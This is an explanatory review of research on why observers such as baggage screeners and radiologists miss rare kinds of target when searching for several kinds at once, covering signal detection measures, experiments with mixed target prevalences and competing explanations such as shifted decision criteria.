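# Why rare kinds of target are missed when people search for several kinds at once

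## Looking for several kinds of target: terms and measures

Visual search is the task of finding a thing of interest, the target, among other things. Laboratory studies usually ask for one kind of target, such as a letter T among letter Ls, but people who search for a living tend to look for several kinds at once. A baggage screener checks the same X-ray image for guns, knives and explosives, and a radiologist checks the same scan for several signs of disease. Experiments have found that such observers miss a kind of target more often when that kind seldom appears, even if targets overall are common. The finding may also apply to approvers, people who must allow or refuse each action that an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) proposes, and who have many kinds of harm to watch for. Applying it to them is an inference, though, because most of the measurements come from visual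 search.

Security screening is the standard example of searching for several kinds of target. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, describe the job as choosing between "clear" and "reject", often in about six seconds. Prohibited items include guns, knives, explosives, liquids and narcotics. The X-ray machine colours metals blue, organic matter (most explosives, but also food and clothing) orange, and materials in between green. Objects overlap and show through one another. A screener may reject a bag because a knife is plainly visible or because the clutter makes it impossible to rule one out. A hand search usually follows in either case.

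When screeners clear a bag, they judge that it contains none of the targets on their list, including guns, knives, explosives and items they have never seen outside training. Some of these targets are much more common than others. Passengers often leave razor blades in their bags by accident but very rarely pack a bomb, as Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2010) point out in *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items*.

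Animals face a similar problem, and zoologists noticed it first. *Overcoming Hurdles in Translating Visual Search Research*, by Clark, Cain and colleagues, traces the idea to Edward Poulton, who observed in 1890 that a bird has more trouble hunting for several kinds of prey at once than for one. A moth species can therefore benefit from having many wing patterns. In 1960 Tinbergen added that insect-eating birds narrow their search to a few prey types, either the most common or the ones they have seen most recently. This helps birds find food, but a screener who did the same would get very good at finding common items such as razor blades and would probably miss rarer ones.

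### The low-prevalence effect

In the first modern experiments, researchers studied a simpler question, how the rarity of targets of any kind affects search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had observers search displays somewhat like baggage images, and varied the share of trials that held a target (a trial is one display and one answer). Observers missed 7% of the targets when 50% of trials held one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, according to figures in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013). Psychologists call this rise in the miss rate the low-prevalence effect. Observers hardly ever reported a target that was not there.

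Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got nearly the same numbers with different pictures. Their observers looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. They missed 10% of the tools when half the displays held one, 19% when one in ten did, and 31% when one in fifty did. False alarms stayed below 1% throughout. In the rarest condition, each observer's thousand trials included only twenty tools.

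The two teams disagreed about the cause. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner proposed that people who repeatedly answer "no" correctly start to give up the search too early. Fleck and Mitroff suspected mistakes in responding more than failures to see the target. They let a second group of observers press a key to take back their previous answer, and that group missed only 10% of the rarest tools. On this evidence, they doubted that the effect would be a problem for radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while the students in the experiment took less than three seconds. Later work has weakened that doubt. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for road hazards.

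### Overall prevalence and category prevalence

One number is enough to describe how rare targets are when there is only one kind, but two are needed when there are several. Overall prevalence is the share of trials or cases that contain a target of any kind. Category prevalence is the share that contain a target of one particular kind, or target category, such as knives or explosives.

The overall prevalence of targets can be much higher than the prevalence of any one kind. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per thousand women, according to Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, which is far below the 50% prevalence of a typical experiment. Any single sign of cancer is rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, put the cancer rate in mammography at about 0.5% and the rate of one sign, a distortion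 in the structure of the breast tissue, at less than 0.05%.

Researchers have not agreed on terms for these two quantities, which can confuse readers. Mitroff and Biggs use "prevalence" for the presence of any target and "frequency" for how often one specific type appears. Fleck and Mitroff use both words for the same thing. Godwin and colleagues speak of the prevalence of a single target, and call the split between two kinds "relative prevalence". Madhavan and colleagues use "base rate". An experiment described as having "50% prevalence" may therefore include a target that appears on only 5% of trials. In Godwin and colleagues' experiment, metal weapons appeared on 45% of trials and bombs on 5%, or the other way round.

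### Hits, misses and false alarms

A yes-or-no answer can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose a screener checks 1,000 bags in a laboratory test, and half of them contain a prohibited item. The counts below are invented.

| | Screener rejects the bag | Screener clears the bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag holds a prohibited item | 435 hits | 65 misses | 500 |
| Bag is harmless | 25 false alarms | 475 correct rejections | 500 |

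The hit rate is the share of targets that the screener reports, here 435 out of 500, or 87%. The miss rate is the remainder, 13%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the screener rejects, 25 out of 500, or 5%.

Neither the hit rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. A screener who rejected every bag would score a perfect hit rate and a 100% false alarm rate. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, set out the usual way of dealing with this, which is signal detection theory. The theory treats each bag as giving the observer some amount of evidence that a target is present. Bags with targets give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so some harmless bags look worse than some dangerous ones. The observer picks a threshold and says "present" whenever the evidence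 exceeds it. That threshold is the criterion. Sensitivity, written d', is how far apart the two sorts of bag lie on the scale of evidence, in units of their standard deviation:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. The usual measure of the criterion, c, takes the same two quantities and averages them:

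c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A c of zero means that the observer doesn't lean either way, and a positive c means that the observer leans towards "absent". The screener in the table has a d' of about 2.77 and a c of about 0.26, so the screener is good at telling the bags apart but slightly reluctant to reject one.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets on 40 to 60% of trials and one with targets on 1 to 30%. When targets were rare, observers' criteria were on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

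That shift is probably smaller in working life than the studies suggest. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. The shift was also larger in experiments where observers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and many people who search for a living get no such feedback.

There is also a problem with d' itself. The formula assumes that the evidence from dangerous bags varies as much as the evidence from harmless ones. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 certified airport screeners judge X-ray images both in their normal way and with an instruction to reject more readily. If d' measured ability alone, the instruction should have left it where it was, but it fell. A second experiment, with confidence ratings from 124 screeners, also went against d'. One possible reason is that prohibited items differ in how hard they are to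 spot, which spreads out the evidence from dangerous bags, and a search for many kinds of item seems especially likely to run into this. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating a second measure alongside d':

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

In this formula, s is the spread of the evidence from harmless bags divided by the spread from dangerous ones, and they suggest setting it at 0.5. The correction matters especially for rare targets. If s is below 1, d' rises when observers become more reluctant to say "present", even if their skill has not improved. An unchanged d' at low prevalence, such as Caruso and colleagues found, could therefore hide a modest loss of real sensitivity.

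When screeners search for several kinds of target but give only one answer, all the kinds share one false alarm rate. If a screener rejects a harmless bag, researchers cannot tell from the answer whether the screener thought they saw a knife or a bomb. If the hit rate for bombs is low, the screener may be bad at recognising bombs or may need a lot of evidence before deciding that one is present, and the counts alone cannot separate these two explanations. An experiment with one key for "knife" and another for "bomb" could separate them. Caruso and colleagues accepted experiments with several targets of unequal prevalence only if observers had a separate key for each target. Their pooled result is therefore mainly about targets that are rare overall, and it cannot be assumed to apply to a rare kind among common ones.

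Outside the laboratory, nobody can complete the table, because misses go unrecorded. Wolfe notes that a patient whose cancer a radiologist overlooked may leave the clinic and never come to a researcher's attention. Airports address this with seeded tests, which place a known target among real cases so that supervisors can see who catches it. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes pictures of dangerous items on the X-ray images of real luggage, a method called threat image projection. Clark and colleagues say the method is meant to keep screeners alert, measure how well they do, and offset the rarity of real threats.

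### The overall miss rate as a weighted average

Suppose that a case contains at most one target. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the category prevalences, and h₁, h₂ and so on for the hit rates in each category. The overall hit rate H is then the average of the category hit rates, weighted by category prevalence:

H = (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The bottom line of the fraction is just the overall prevalence. The same formula works for miss rates, with misses in place of hits.

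Now take the 1,000 bags from the table and suppose that 450 of them hold a common kind of item and 50 hold a rare kind. The screener misses 10% of the common kind and 40% of the rare kind. That makes 45 misses and 20 misses, or 65 out of 500:

(0.45 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.13

The overall miss rate is 13%, only three points higher than the rate for the common kind, although the screener misses two in five of the rare items. Even if the screener missed all 50 rare items, the overall miss rate would rise only to 19%.

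The weighting also distorts the apparent value of an improvement. If training halved the misses of the common kind, from 10% to 5%, the overall miss rate would drop from 13% to 8.5%. If it halved the misses of the rare kind, from 40% to 20%, the overall rate would drop only to 11%. A supervisor who judged training by the overall rate would choose the first course, and would be right if all prohibited items were equally dangerous. But bombs are more dangerous than razor blades, and the formula weights each kind only by how often it appears, regardless of the harm a miss could do.

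Measuring the miss rate for the rare kind separately takes a lot of trials. In this example, searchers checking 1,000 bags have 450 chances to miss the common kind but only 50 to miss the rare one. At an airport's real rates, the rare kind might not appear in 1,000 bags at all.

### Several possible kinds, or several targets in one image

"Multiple-target search" can mean two things. In one, the observer must look for several kinds of target, but each image contains at most one target. In the other, a single image may contain two or more targets, and the observer must find them all. Clark and colleagues discuss both under a single heading. Their example of the first is searching a suitcase for a gun or a bomb, and their example of the second is searching one medical X-ray for several fractures.

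Godwin and colleagues explicitly warn against confusing searches for several kinds of target with searches of images that contain several targets. Each of their displays contained twelve objects, at most one of which was a weapon or a bomb, and "present" was a complete and correct answer for either. An observer who missed a bomb had not been distracted by finding a gun in the same picture, because there was no gun to find. When an image does contain several targets, finding one can make an observer less likely to report another. Radiologists named this problem "satisfaction of search", and psychologists now often call it "subsequent search misses".

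A bag that a screener rejects because of a razor blade usually goes to a hand search, which gives somebody a second chance to find whatever else is in it. A radiologist who reports one tumour and overlooks another may get no second chance. When some cases hold two kinds of target at once, the category prevalences also add up to more than the overall prevalence. If 45% of bags hold the common kind, 5% hold the rare kind and 2% hold both, the overall prevalence is 48%. If a bag holds both a razor blade and a bomb, a screener who sees only the blade can still score a "hit".

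## Experiments that keep targets common overall but make one kind rare

In most of the experiments described so far, targets of any kind were rare, so "absent" was nearly always the right answer. Observers may therefore have missed targets only because they pressed "absent" out of habit or gave up the search too early. Neither explanation fits a screener who often finds other prohibited items but misses a bomb.

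Researchers can largely set both explanations aside by keeping the overall prevalence of targets at 50% while making some kinds rarer than others. The table compares this design with two simpler ones.

| Design | Trials with kind A | Trials with kind B | Trials with any target | Score for always answering "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind, common | 50% | none | 50% | 50% |
| One kind, rare | 5% | none | 5% | 95% |
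| Two kinds, one of them rare | 45% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, someone who always answered "absent" would be wrong half the time, just as with a single common target. People therefore don't form a habit of saying "absent", and giving up early leads to as many missed targets as it does in an ordinary experiment. Researchers can then check whether people miss kind B more often when it appears on 5% of trials than when it appears on 25% or 45%.

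Early quitting is harder to rule out than habit, because if people look for A first and B afterwards, those who stop early will mostly miss Bs. The design also gives people good reason to keep searching but little reason to search for B, since someone who found every A and ignored B completely would still be right on 95% of trials. A screener whose employer counted only correct decisions would have much the same incentives.

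### The stimulus probability effect

The idea is much older than the work on baggage screening. In *Presentation probability and choice time* (1964), LaBerge and Tweedy showed people coloured shapes and asked them to press one button for red or blue and another for green. Red and blue together made up half the trials, so each button was correct equally often, but one of those two colours appeared more often than the other. According to Godwin and colleagues, people responded faster and more accurately to the more common of the two, although both required the same button.

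A habit of pressing one button can't explain that difference. Giving up the search too early can't explain it either, because these experiments show one item at a time and require no search. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about how people find a gun in a cluttered suitcase.

Psychologists call this the stimulus probability effect, and they studied it for decades, mostly with single letters. In *The Influence of Real-World Factors on Threat Detection Performance*, a doctoral thesis on airport screening, Godwin (2008) points out that nobody had connected this literature with the newer work on rare targets. The two were decades apart and used different terms, but researchers in both disagreed about whether frequency helps people to perceive the target or only to press the right key.

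In the older experiments, the rare target was no longer at a disadvantage when it looked like the common one, according to two 1981 papers that Godwin cites, one by Miller and Bauer and the other by Dykes and Pascal. If that holds for baggage, screeners' daily practice with ordinary knives may help them find an unusual sort of knife, but it would not help them find an explosive that looks like none of the other targets.

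### Four kinds of tool

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues brought the design into visual search in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Their observers searched simulated baggage images for tools and pressed the same key for any tool they found. Four kinds of tool, including drills and hammers, appeared on 1%, 5%, 10% and 34% of trials, so half of all trials included a tool. The rarer a kind was, the more often observers missed it.

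These experiments were partly meant to find a way to reduce misses of rare targets. Adding many common targets did not improve detection of the rare ones, as it should have if observers miss rare targets because they hardly ever find anything. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) lists both adding common targets and mixing kinds of target at different frequencies among several remedies tried without success in the 2007 paper.

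Godwin objects that Wolfe and colleagues had observers search for one kind of tool alone only at 1% or 50% prevalence, so the kinds at 5%, 10% and 34% had no matching controls. Searching for four kinds is harder than searching for one, and without those controls some of the extra misses could come from that difficulty rather than from rarity. Godwin also objects that observers raised too few false alarms for a signal detection analysis and that the paper gave no response times.

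The point about controls matters when comparing a mixed search with a search for one kind. It matters less for the central result, because observers were looking for all four kinds at once. Any difficulty this added was the same whether a trial contained a common tool or a rare one, and observers still missed the rare ones more often.

### Guns, knives and explosives

Godwin and colleagues designed their 2010 experiment to add the missing controls. They recruited 18 students with no experience of X-ray images. In every session, each student did three searches, one for metal weapons, one for explosives and one for both at once. The metal weapons were guns and knives, which the researchers treated as a single kind because both show up blue on the X-ray. Earlier work by members of the same team had found that people can search for the two as one category.

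Each search had 160 trials, half of them with a target. The searches for one kind were the same for everybody. In the search for both kinds, three groups of six saw different mixtures:

| Group | Trials with a metal weapon | Trials with an explosive | Trials with no target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal weapons common | 72 (45%) | 8 (5%) | 80 (50%) |
| Equal shares | 40 (25%) | 40 (25%) | 80 (50%) |
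| Explosives common | 8 (5%) | 72 (45%) | 80 (50%) |

The students pressed "present" or "absent" at their own pace, and the computer sounded a tone after each mistake. They did four sessions of about 45 minutes. The researchers treated the first as practice and left it out of the analysis.

The mixture did not reliably affect overall performance. The three groups had similar overall error rates (p = .65), response times and criteria, and their sensitivity did not differ reliably. Across all 18 students, d' averaged 1.8 in the search for both kinds, compared with 2.4 for metal weapons alone and 2.2 for explosives alone. This drop is the dual-target cost, the loss of speed and accuracy when people search for two kinds of target instead of one, and it appeared with every mixture.

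The rare kind has little effect on the totals, though, because it makes up only a tenth of the targets. When the researchers analysed each kind separately, students missed metal weapons more often, and took longer to find them, when the weapons appeared on 5% of trials than when they appeared on 45% (p < .05 for both). The group that saw metal weapons on 25% of trials did not differ reliably from either of the others.

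The results for explosives were weaker, with no reliable effect of rarity on misses (p = .25) or response times (p = .11). The researchers then combined the two measures by dividing each response time by the proportion of correct answers. Someone who takes three seconds and is right 90% of the time scores 3.3, and higher scores are worse. Scores were worse for rare explosives than for common ones (p < .05), and the same was true of metal weapons.

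Godwin and colleagues think that the explosives were hard for untrained people to find, which made the results too variable to show an effect on either measure alone. This is plausible, but slow answers alone can raise the combined score, so the score does not establish that students missed more explosives when explosives were rare. The paper concludes that people are better at detecting whichever kind is common, but the miss rates do not fully support this.

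The experiment was also very small. The rare kind appeared only eight times in each student's session, so one miss raised the miss rate for that session by 12.5 points. Over the three sessions that counted, each student had only 24 chances to miss it. The experiment also compared different people, with six seeing metal weapons rarely and another six seeing them often. People vary widely at this sort of task. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which three of 40 observers found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. One or two unusual people could easily shift the average of a group of six.

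The students who missed rare metal weapons had plenty of recent practice at finding metal weapons. Every student saw 80 of them per session in the search for metal weapons alone, on top of those in the mixed search. This answers the objection that people miss rare things because they don't know what they look like.

The students also kept looking for the rare kind. They still found some of the rare targets, and whichever mixture they had, they took longer to clear an empty display when searching for both kinds than when searching for one. If the first group had stopped looking for explosives, they should have cleared an empty display about as quickly as when they searched for metal weapons alone.

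The students had a single "present" key, so the equal criteria apply only to the two kinds taken together. Godwin, who describes the same experiment in the thesis, explains that the students were not asked to name the target because that would have required a separate response for each kind. One of those responses would seldom have been used, so habit would again have been a possible explanation. A researcher has to choose between ruling out habit and measuring a criterion for each kind.

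All 18 observers were novices. Later in the thesis, Godwin tested airport screeners and found that they showed both the low-prevalence effect and the dual-target cost, so training does not seem to remove either.

### Three household objects

An experiment with only two kinds of target can't show whether rarity has a graded effect, because people might favour the most likely target and give all the others little priority. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, tested for a graded effect with three targets.

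The experiment had 36 participants, recruited online, and the analysis included 34 of them. The pictures showed eleven household objects, such as a kettle, a helmet and a backpack. For each person, the computer picked three objects at random as targets and used the other eight as distractors. Every display had eight objects in a ring, and half of the 400 displays included one target. The most common target appeared in 70% of the displays that had a target (35% of all displays), the middle one in 20% (10% of all displays) and the rarest in 10% (5% of all displays).

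This design avoids some of the earlier problems. Each person searched for all three targets, so the comparison is within people, not between groups. Because the targets were chosen at random, an object that was hard to see was as likely to be common as rare. After answering "present", people had to say where in the ring the target had been, so the researchers could check that people had really found it.

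People missed the middle target more often than the common one, and the rarest target most often. They also took longer to find rarer targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues report the differences in misses as log odds, where the odds of a miss are the number of misses divided by the number of hits. The odds rose by a factor of e^1.12, or about 3.1, from the common target to the middle one, and by a further factor of e^1.01, or about 2.7, from the middle target to the rarest. The odds of missing the rarest target were therefore about eight times the odds of missing the most common one.

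The task was easy. According to the fitted model, a typical person missed fewer than one in ten of even the rarest targets, so the eightfold rise in the odds of a miss amounts to a few percentage points. In a harder task, the same ratio would mean many more misses. The researchers repeated the 70/20/10 split with a new group of 36, who earned points towards a lottery only for correct answers given within one second. Every target was worth the same number of points. People made more errors overall, and the odds of missing the rarest target were still about seven times the odds of missing the most common.

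Hadjipanayi and colleagues conclude that people can rank several targets by how likely they are, rather than just favouring one. People missed the rarest target more often than the middle one, which supports this conclusion, since people who favoured only the most common target should have missed the other two equally often. However, these miss rates are averages across people. If some people neglected only the rarest target while others neglected both of the less common ones, the average miss rate would still rise with each rarer target, even though nobody was ranking them.

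Repetition could also explain why people find the common target faster. It often appears twice in a row, and people respond faster to something they have just seen. The researchers checked this in the timed experiment by picking out trials on which the common target followed a trial of another type. People still found it faster than they found the rarer targets, so repetition does not account for the whole speed advantage. The researchers did not run the same check on misses.

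Unlike screeners, people in this task searched for one particular kettle rather than kettles in general, and they saw the same eight distractors throughout. They also knew how often each target would appear, because a screen at the start of each block showed the three targets with their percentages. Some may have deliberately concentrated on the target that would earn them the most correct answers.

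### Continuous monitoring

In all these experiments, people search separate images and must give an answer for each one. A lifeguard or someone monitoring surveillance cameras watches continuously and usually responds only on seeing something wrong. The experiments in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) recreate this kind of work. In one, 28 students (after exclusions) watched 24 small bars that kept changing colour and rotating. Occasionally a bar turned a particular green or stopped upright, stayed that way for two seconds, and then changed again. The students pressed one key for green and another for upright.

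Each student did two 15-minute sessions. One session had 60 green targets and 10 upright ones, and the other had the reverse. There was no "absent" key to press by habit and no way to end the search early. Even so, students missed a larger share of each kind of target when it was rare, by 12.1 percentage points on average. False alarms did not change reliably.

In a follow-up with fewer bars, either 4 or 12, students again missed upright targets more often when these were rare, but rarity did not have this effect on green targets. Averaged over both kinds, rarity raised the miss rate by 7.6 percentage points. A reasonable explanation for the mixed result is that students missed only 6.4% of green targets overall, which left little room for a difference to appear. This suggests that rarity does most harm to the detection of targets that are already hard to see.

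These experiments give the clearest measure of the effect. When one kind of target appeared six times as often as the other, the rare kind was missed about 8 to 12 percentage points more often. In two companion experiments, the students searched for a single kind of target that was either frequent or rare, and rarity raised the miss rate by 7.2 and 8.2 points. The displays differed, so the comparison is rough, but rarity increased misses at least as much when another kind of target was common as when the rare kind was the only target.

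Using two keys is a weakness here, for the reason Godwin gave. Students used the key for the rare kind less often, and some may have been slow to reach for it or pressed the wrong one. But they had more than two seconds to respond to each target, so slowness alone seems unlikely to produce a difference of this size.

Unlike in some other experiments with changing displays, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2018) found no effect of overall prevalence on misses when people watched for a colour among 108 changing squares. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* attributes this to distractors very close to the target colour. People who saw more targets may have learned to tell these distractors from targets, and people who saw few raised many more false alarms.

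### Hazards on the road

Beanland and colleagues (2014) asked people in a driving simulator to report every bus and motorcycle they saw. Buses were common and motorcycles rare for some drivers, and the reverse was true for others. Drivers took longer to detect whichever vehicle was rare. The task was much closer to real life than searching a ring of kettles and helmets, but the result is about delays, not misses.

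In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people a third of a second of real dashboard video per trial and asked whether it contained a hazard, which could be a pedestrian, an animal, a loose object or another vehicle. People missed 18.2% of the hazards when half the clips contained one and 39.7% when 4% did, while false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Another group, who could correct their answers, still missed 34.1% of the rare hazards, against 18.0% of the common ones. In a further experiment, the miss rate rose from 36.6% when 10% of clips contained a hazard to 56.9% when 1% did. Warning people about the effect beforehand made no reliable difference.

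These differences are large, but they come from changing the overall prevalence. All the hazards became rare together, and the paper does not compare, for example, rare animals with common cars. It does show that the effect occurs even when the hazards are varied.

Kosovicheva and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared without feedback. In the experiments above, people learned after every clip whether they had been right. When the researchers removed that feedback, people missed 26.6% of the rare hazards and 23.6% of the common ones, which is not a reliable difference. When people got feedback only after a miss, they missed 25.6% of the rare hazards and 16.1% of the common ones. The pooled results of Caruso and colleagues likewise showed larger shifts where people had feedback after every trial.

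The tendency to miss a rare kind of target among common ones may not depend on feedback in the same way. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe feedback only for their later experiments, and *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* mentions it only for the practice sessions, yet people missed the rare kind more in both studies. They could learn which kind was rare in other ways. Hadjipanayi's observers could read the percentages on the screen, and the students watching the bars could notice which targets they kept finding. Similarly, a screener who finds razor blades every day and has never found a bomb can infer that bombs are rarer without being told about any misses.

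## Why a rare kind is missed even when the observer looks at it

To find a bomb in an X-ray image, a person has to attend to the right part of the image, look at the bomb, recognise it and give the right answer. They can fail at any of these steps. Much of this depends on the target template, the person's mental description of a target. People use it to direct their attention towards objects that resemble the target, and then compare each object they look at with it.

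When a search mixes a common kind of target with a rare one, habit and early quitting are unlikely to explain misses of the rare kind. That leaves guidance and recognition, which researchers can separate with an eye tracker, a camera that records where a person is looking. Guidance failed if the person's eyes never landed on the target, whereas something went wrong later if they fixated it (rested their eyes on it) and still answered "absent".

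### Fixating a target without recognising it

Five years after their X-ray experiment, Godwin, Menneer and several colleagues published a similar one with eye tracking. Again, one target appeared on 45% of trials and another on 5%. According to *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015), people fixated the rare target about as quickly as the common one but were less likely to recognise it once they were looking at it. When they did recognise it, they took longer to respond.

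In *Failures of Perception in the Low-Prevalence Effect*, Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015) also mixed a common kind of target with a rare one. Their observers often failed to recognise rare targets they were looking directly at, and were also less likely to look at them in the first place.

The two teams may have got different results because one team's targets looked more alike than the other's. Attention tuned to the common target also helps people find a rare one that looks similar, but not one that looks different. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* interprets both experiments this way, saying that people were slower to find the rare target only when the two targets were dissimilar. However, that doesn't fit well with Godwin and colleagues' own summary, in which they mention no difference in how soon people fixated the targets.

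Hout and Godwin later co-wrote *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance more weight than Godwin's team did in 2015. They write that people often miss rare targets because they never look at them, and are also more likely to dismiss the ones they do look at. The share of misses from each cause probably depends on the task.

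Two of the tasks in the 2015 work by Hout and colleagues replaced ordinary search with a rapid succession of pictures, which people could not end early. Observers still missed the rare kind more often. This is stronger evidence against early quitting as the explanation than a mixed search alone provides.

People often fail to recognise things they look at, whether or not those things are rare. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) call these "looked but failed to see" errors, and their examples include missing typing mistakes and cyclists at junctions. In *Fixated but Failed to See*, observers looked at the target without recognising it 26.2% of the time. The rate was higher in greyscale pictures than in colour, and higher for living things. Rarity therefore seems to worsen an error people already make.

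A wandering mind could produce the same pattern. Dewis and colleagues had 60 people look for a T among Ls, and after a quarter of the trials asked them whether they had been thinking about the search. The T appeared on 10% of trials for some people and 50% for others. People in the 10% group tended to report more mind wandering, and people missed more targets when their minds wandered. Adding prevalence to statistical models that already included mind wandering did little to improve predictions of misses. The researchers still think prevalence has some direct effect, because the models with and without it were hard to tell apart.

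Mind-wandering is a weaker explanation when one kind of target is rare and another is common. People don't know which kind will appear on the next trial, so their minds should wander as often on trials with a common target as on trials with a rare one. Lapses might still cause people to miss more of the rare kind, if a distracted person can recognise a familiar target but not an unfamiliar one. No experiment with a mixture of targets has tested this.

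### A separate criterion for each kind

Another explanation is that people need more evidence to accept an object as a rare target. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that prevalence affects two thresholds, which Caruso and colleagues describe. The quitting threshold determines how long a person searches before answering "absent". The identification threshold, which applies to each item separately, is how much evidence the person needs to accept that item as a target.

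People who stop searching a display usually stop looking for every kind of target in it, so the quitting threshold can't easily explain why they miss one kind more than another. The identification threshold can explain this if people set it separately for each kind. A screener might then accept a razor blade at a glance but dismiss a bomb that looks just as convincing.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, also look for causes of misses other than quitting. They studied displays that people monitor continuously, which have no separate trials to quit.

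Signal detection theory gives the criterion that would keep errors to a minimum. Take one kind of target, and measure the evidence for it on a scale where non-targets average 0 and targets average d', both with a standard deviation of 1. A given amount of evidence x is then e^(d'x − d'²/2) times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target. To make as few errors as possible, the observer should answer "present" only when this ratio is greater than p(absent) / p(kind), the share of trials without any target divided by the share with this kind. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the criterion:

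criterion = d'/2 + ln(p(absent) / p(kind)) / d'

The first term is the midpoint between non-targets and targets, where the criterion should lie if the two are equally common. The second term moves it upwards as the kind gets rarer. (The measure c, introduced earlier, starts from the midpoint, so it equals the second term alone.)

The table below is illustrative and contains no measured data. It assumes a d' of 2 for every kind and no target on half the trials. It also treats each kind separately, as though the observer were deciding only between that kind and no target.

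| Category prevalence | Criterion | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.05 | 17% | 15% |
| 25% | 1.35 | 26% | 9% |
| 5% | 2.15 | 56% | 2% |
| 5%, if a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |

This observer can tell every kind from a non-target equally well, yet misses 17% of the common kind and 56% of the rare one. If all errors count the same, using a stricter criterion for the rare kind is the right choice because it leads to fewer errors overall. In 1,000 trials, 50 would contain the rare kind and 500 would contain no target. With the rare kind's criterion of 2.15, the observer would miss 28 rare targets and raise 8 false alarms, for a total of 36 errors. With the common kind's criterion of 1.05, the observer would miss only 9 rare targets but raise 73 false alarms, for a total of 82 errors.

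If some errors are worse than others, p(absent) has to be multiplied by how bad a false alarm is, and p(kind) by how bad a miss is. In the last row of the table, a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but empty trials are also ten times as common as trials with the rare kind. The two cancel out, so the logarithm is zero and the criterion returns to the midpoint. The miss rate drops from 56% to 16%, although the observer is no better at seeing the target. A screener who missed 56% of bombs would therefore be behaving sensibly only if a missed bomb were no worse than an unnecessary hand search. Hadjipanayi and colleagues have tested whether rewards can change people's priorities in this way.

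Rarity also matters more when a target is hard to see, because the formula divides the logarithm by d'. With a d' of 3, the miss rates for kinds at 45% and 5% would be 7% and 23%. With a d' of 1, they would be 35% and 96%. This may be why rarity did less harm to detection of the easy green bars in the continuous monitoring experiments. Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026) apply similar reasoning in *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search* to search under poor visibility, which is common in real searches and rare in experiments.

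Real searches differ from the illustration in several ways. An observer with one "present" key who mistakes a bomb for a gun still gives the right answer, so wrongly identifying one kind can hide a miss of another. A display also contains many objects, most of which are never targets, and someone judging them one by one should require even stronger evidence before calling any of them a target. The formula is best used to show which way rarity shifts a sensible observer's judgments, and how much that shift depends on the consequences of errors and the visibility of the target.

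Slow responses to rare targets fit this account too. Psychologists often model a decision as a build-up of evidence that starts between two boundaries, here "target" and "distractor", and ends when it reaches one of them. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026), rarity moves the starting point nearer to "distractor". People then need more evidence to accept a rare target, so they take longer to accept it and are more likely to reject it by mistake.

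It is less clear that people can keep a separate criterion for each kind. *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult* (Son, Park and Hyun, 2016) reports an experiment in which people switched between two searches. The first always had targets on half its trials, and the second had them on 10%, 50% or 90%. The prevalence of targets in the second search affected performance in the first when both used identical items, but not when the items were different. Further tests showed that the overall visual similarity of the items mattered most.

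If the same holds for several kinds within one search, a rare kind that resembles a common one should share the common kind's more lenient criterion. Seeing many ordinary knives would help a screener find an unusual knife, but not a block of explosive. This agrees with older experiments on single letters, in which rare targets were at no disadvantage if they looked like common ones. The prediction is still an extrapolation, because Son and colleagues studied two separate searches.

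Hout and colleagues call these misses failures of perception, but according to the criterion account, they are decisions made on too little evidence. Eye tracking can't show which is right, because the eyes rest on the target in either case. The two descriptions may not differ much, since a person who dismisses a bomb after a quarter of a second may never be aware of seeing anything like one.

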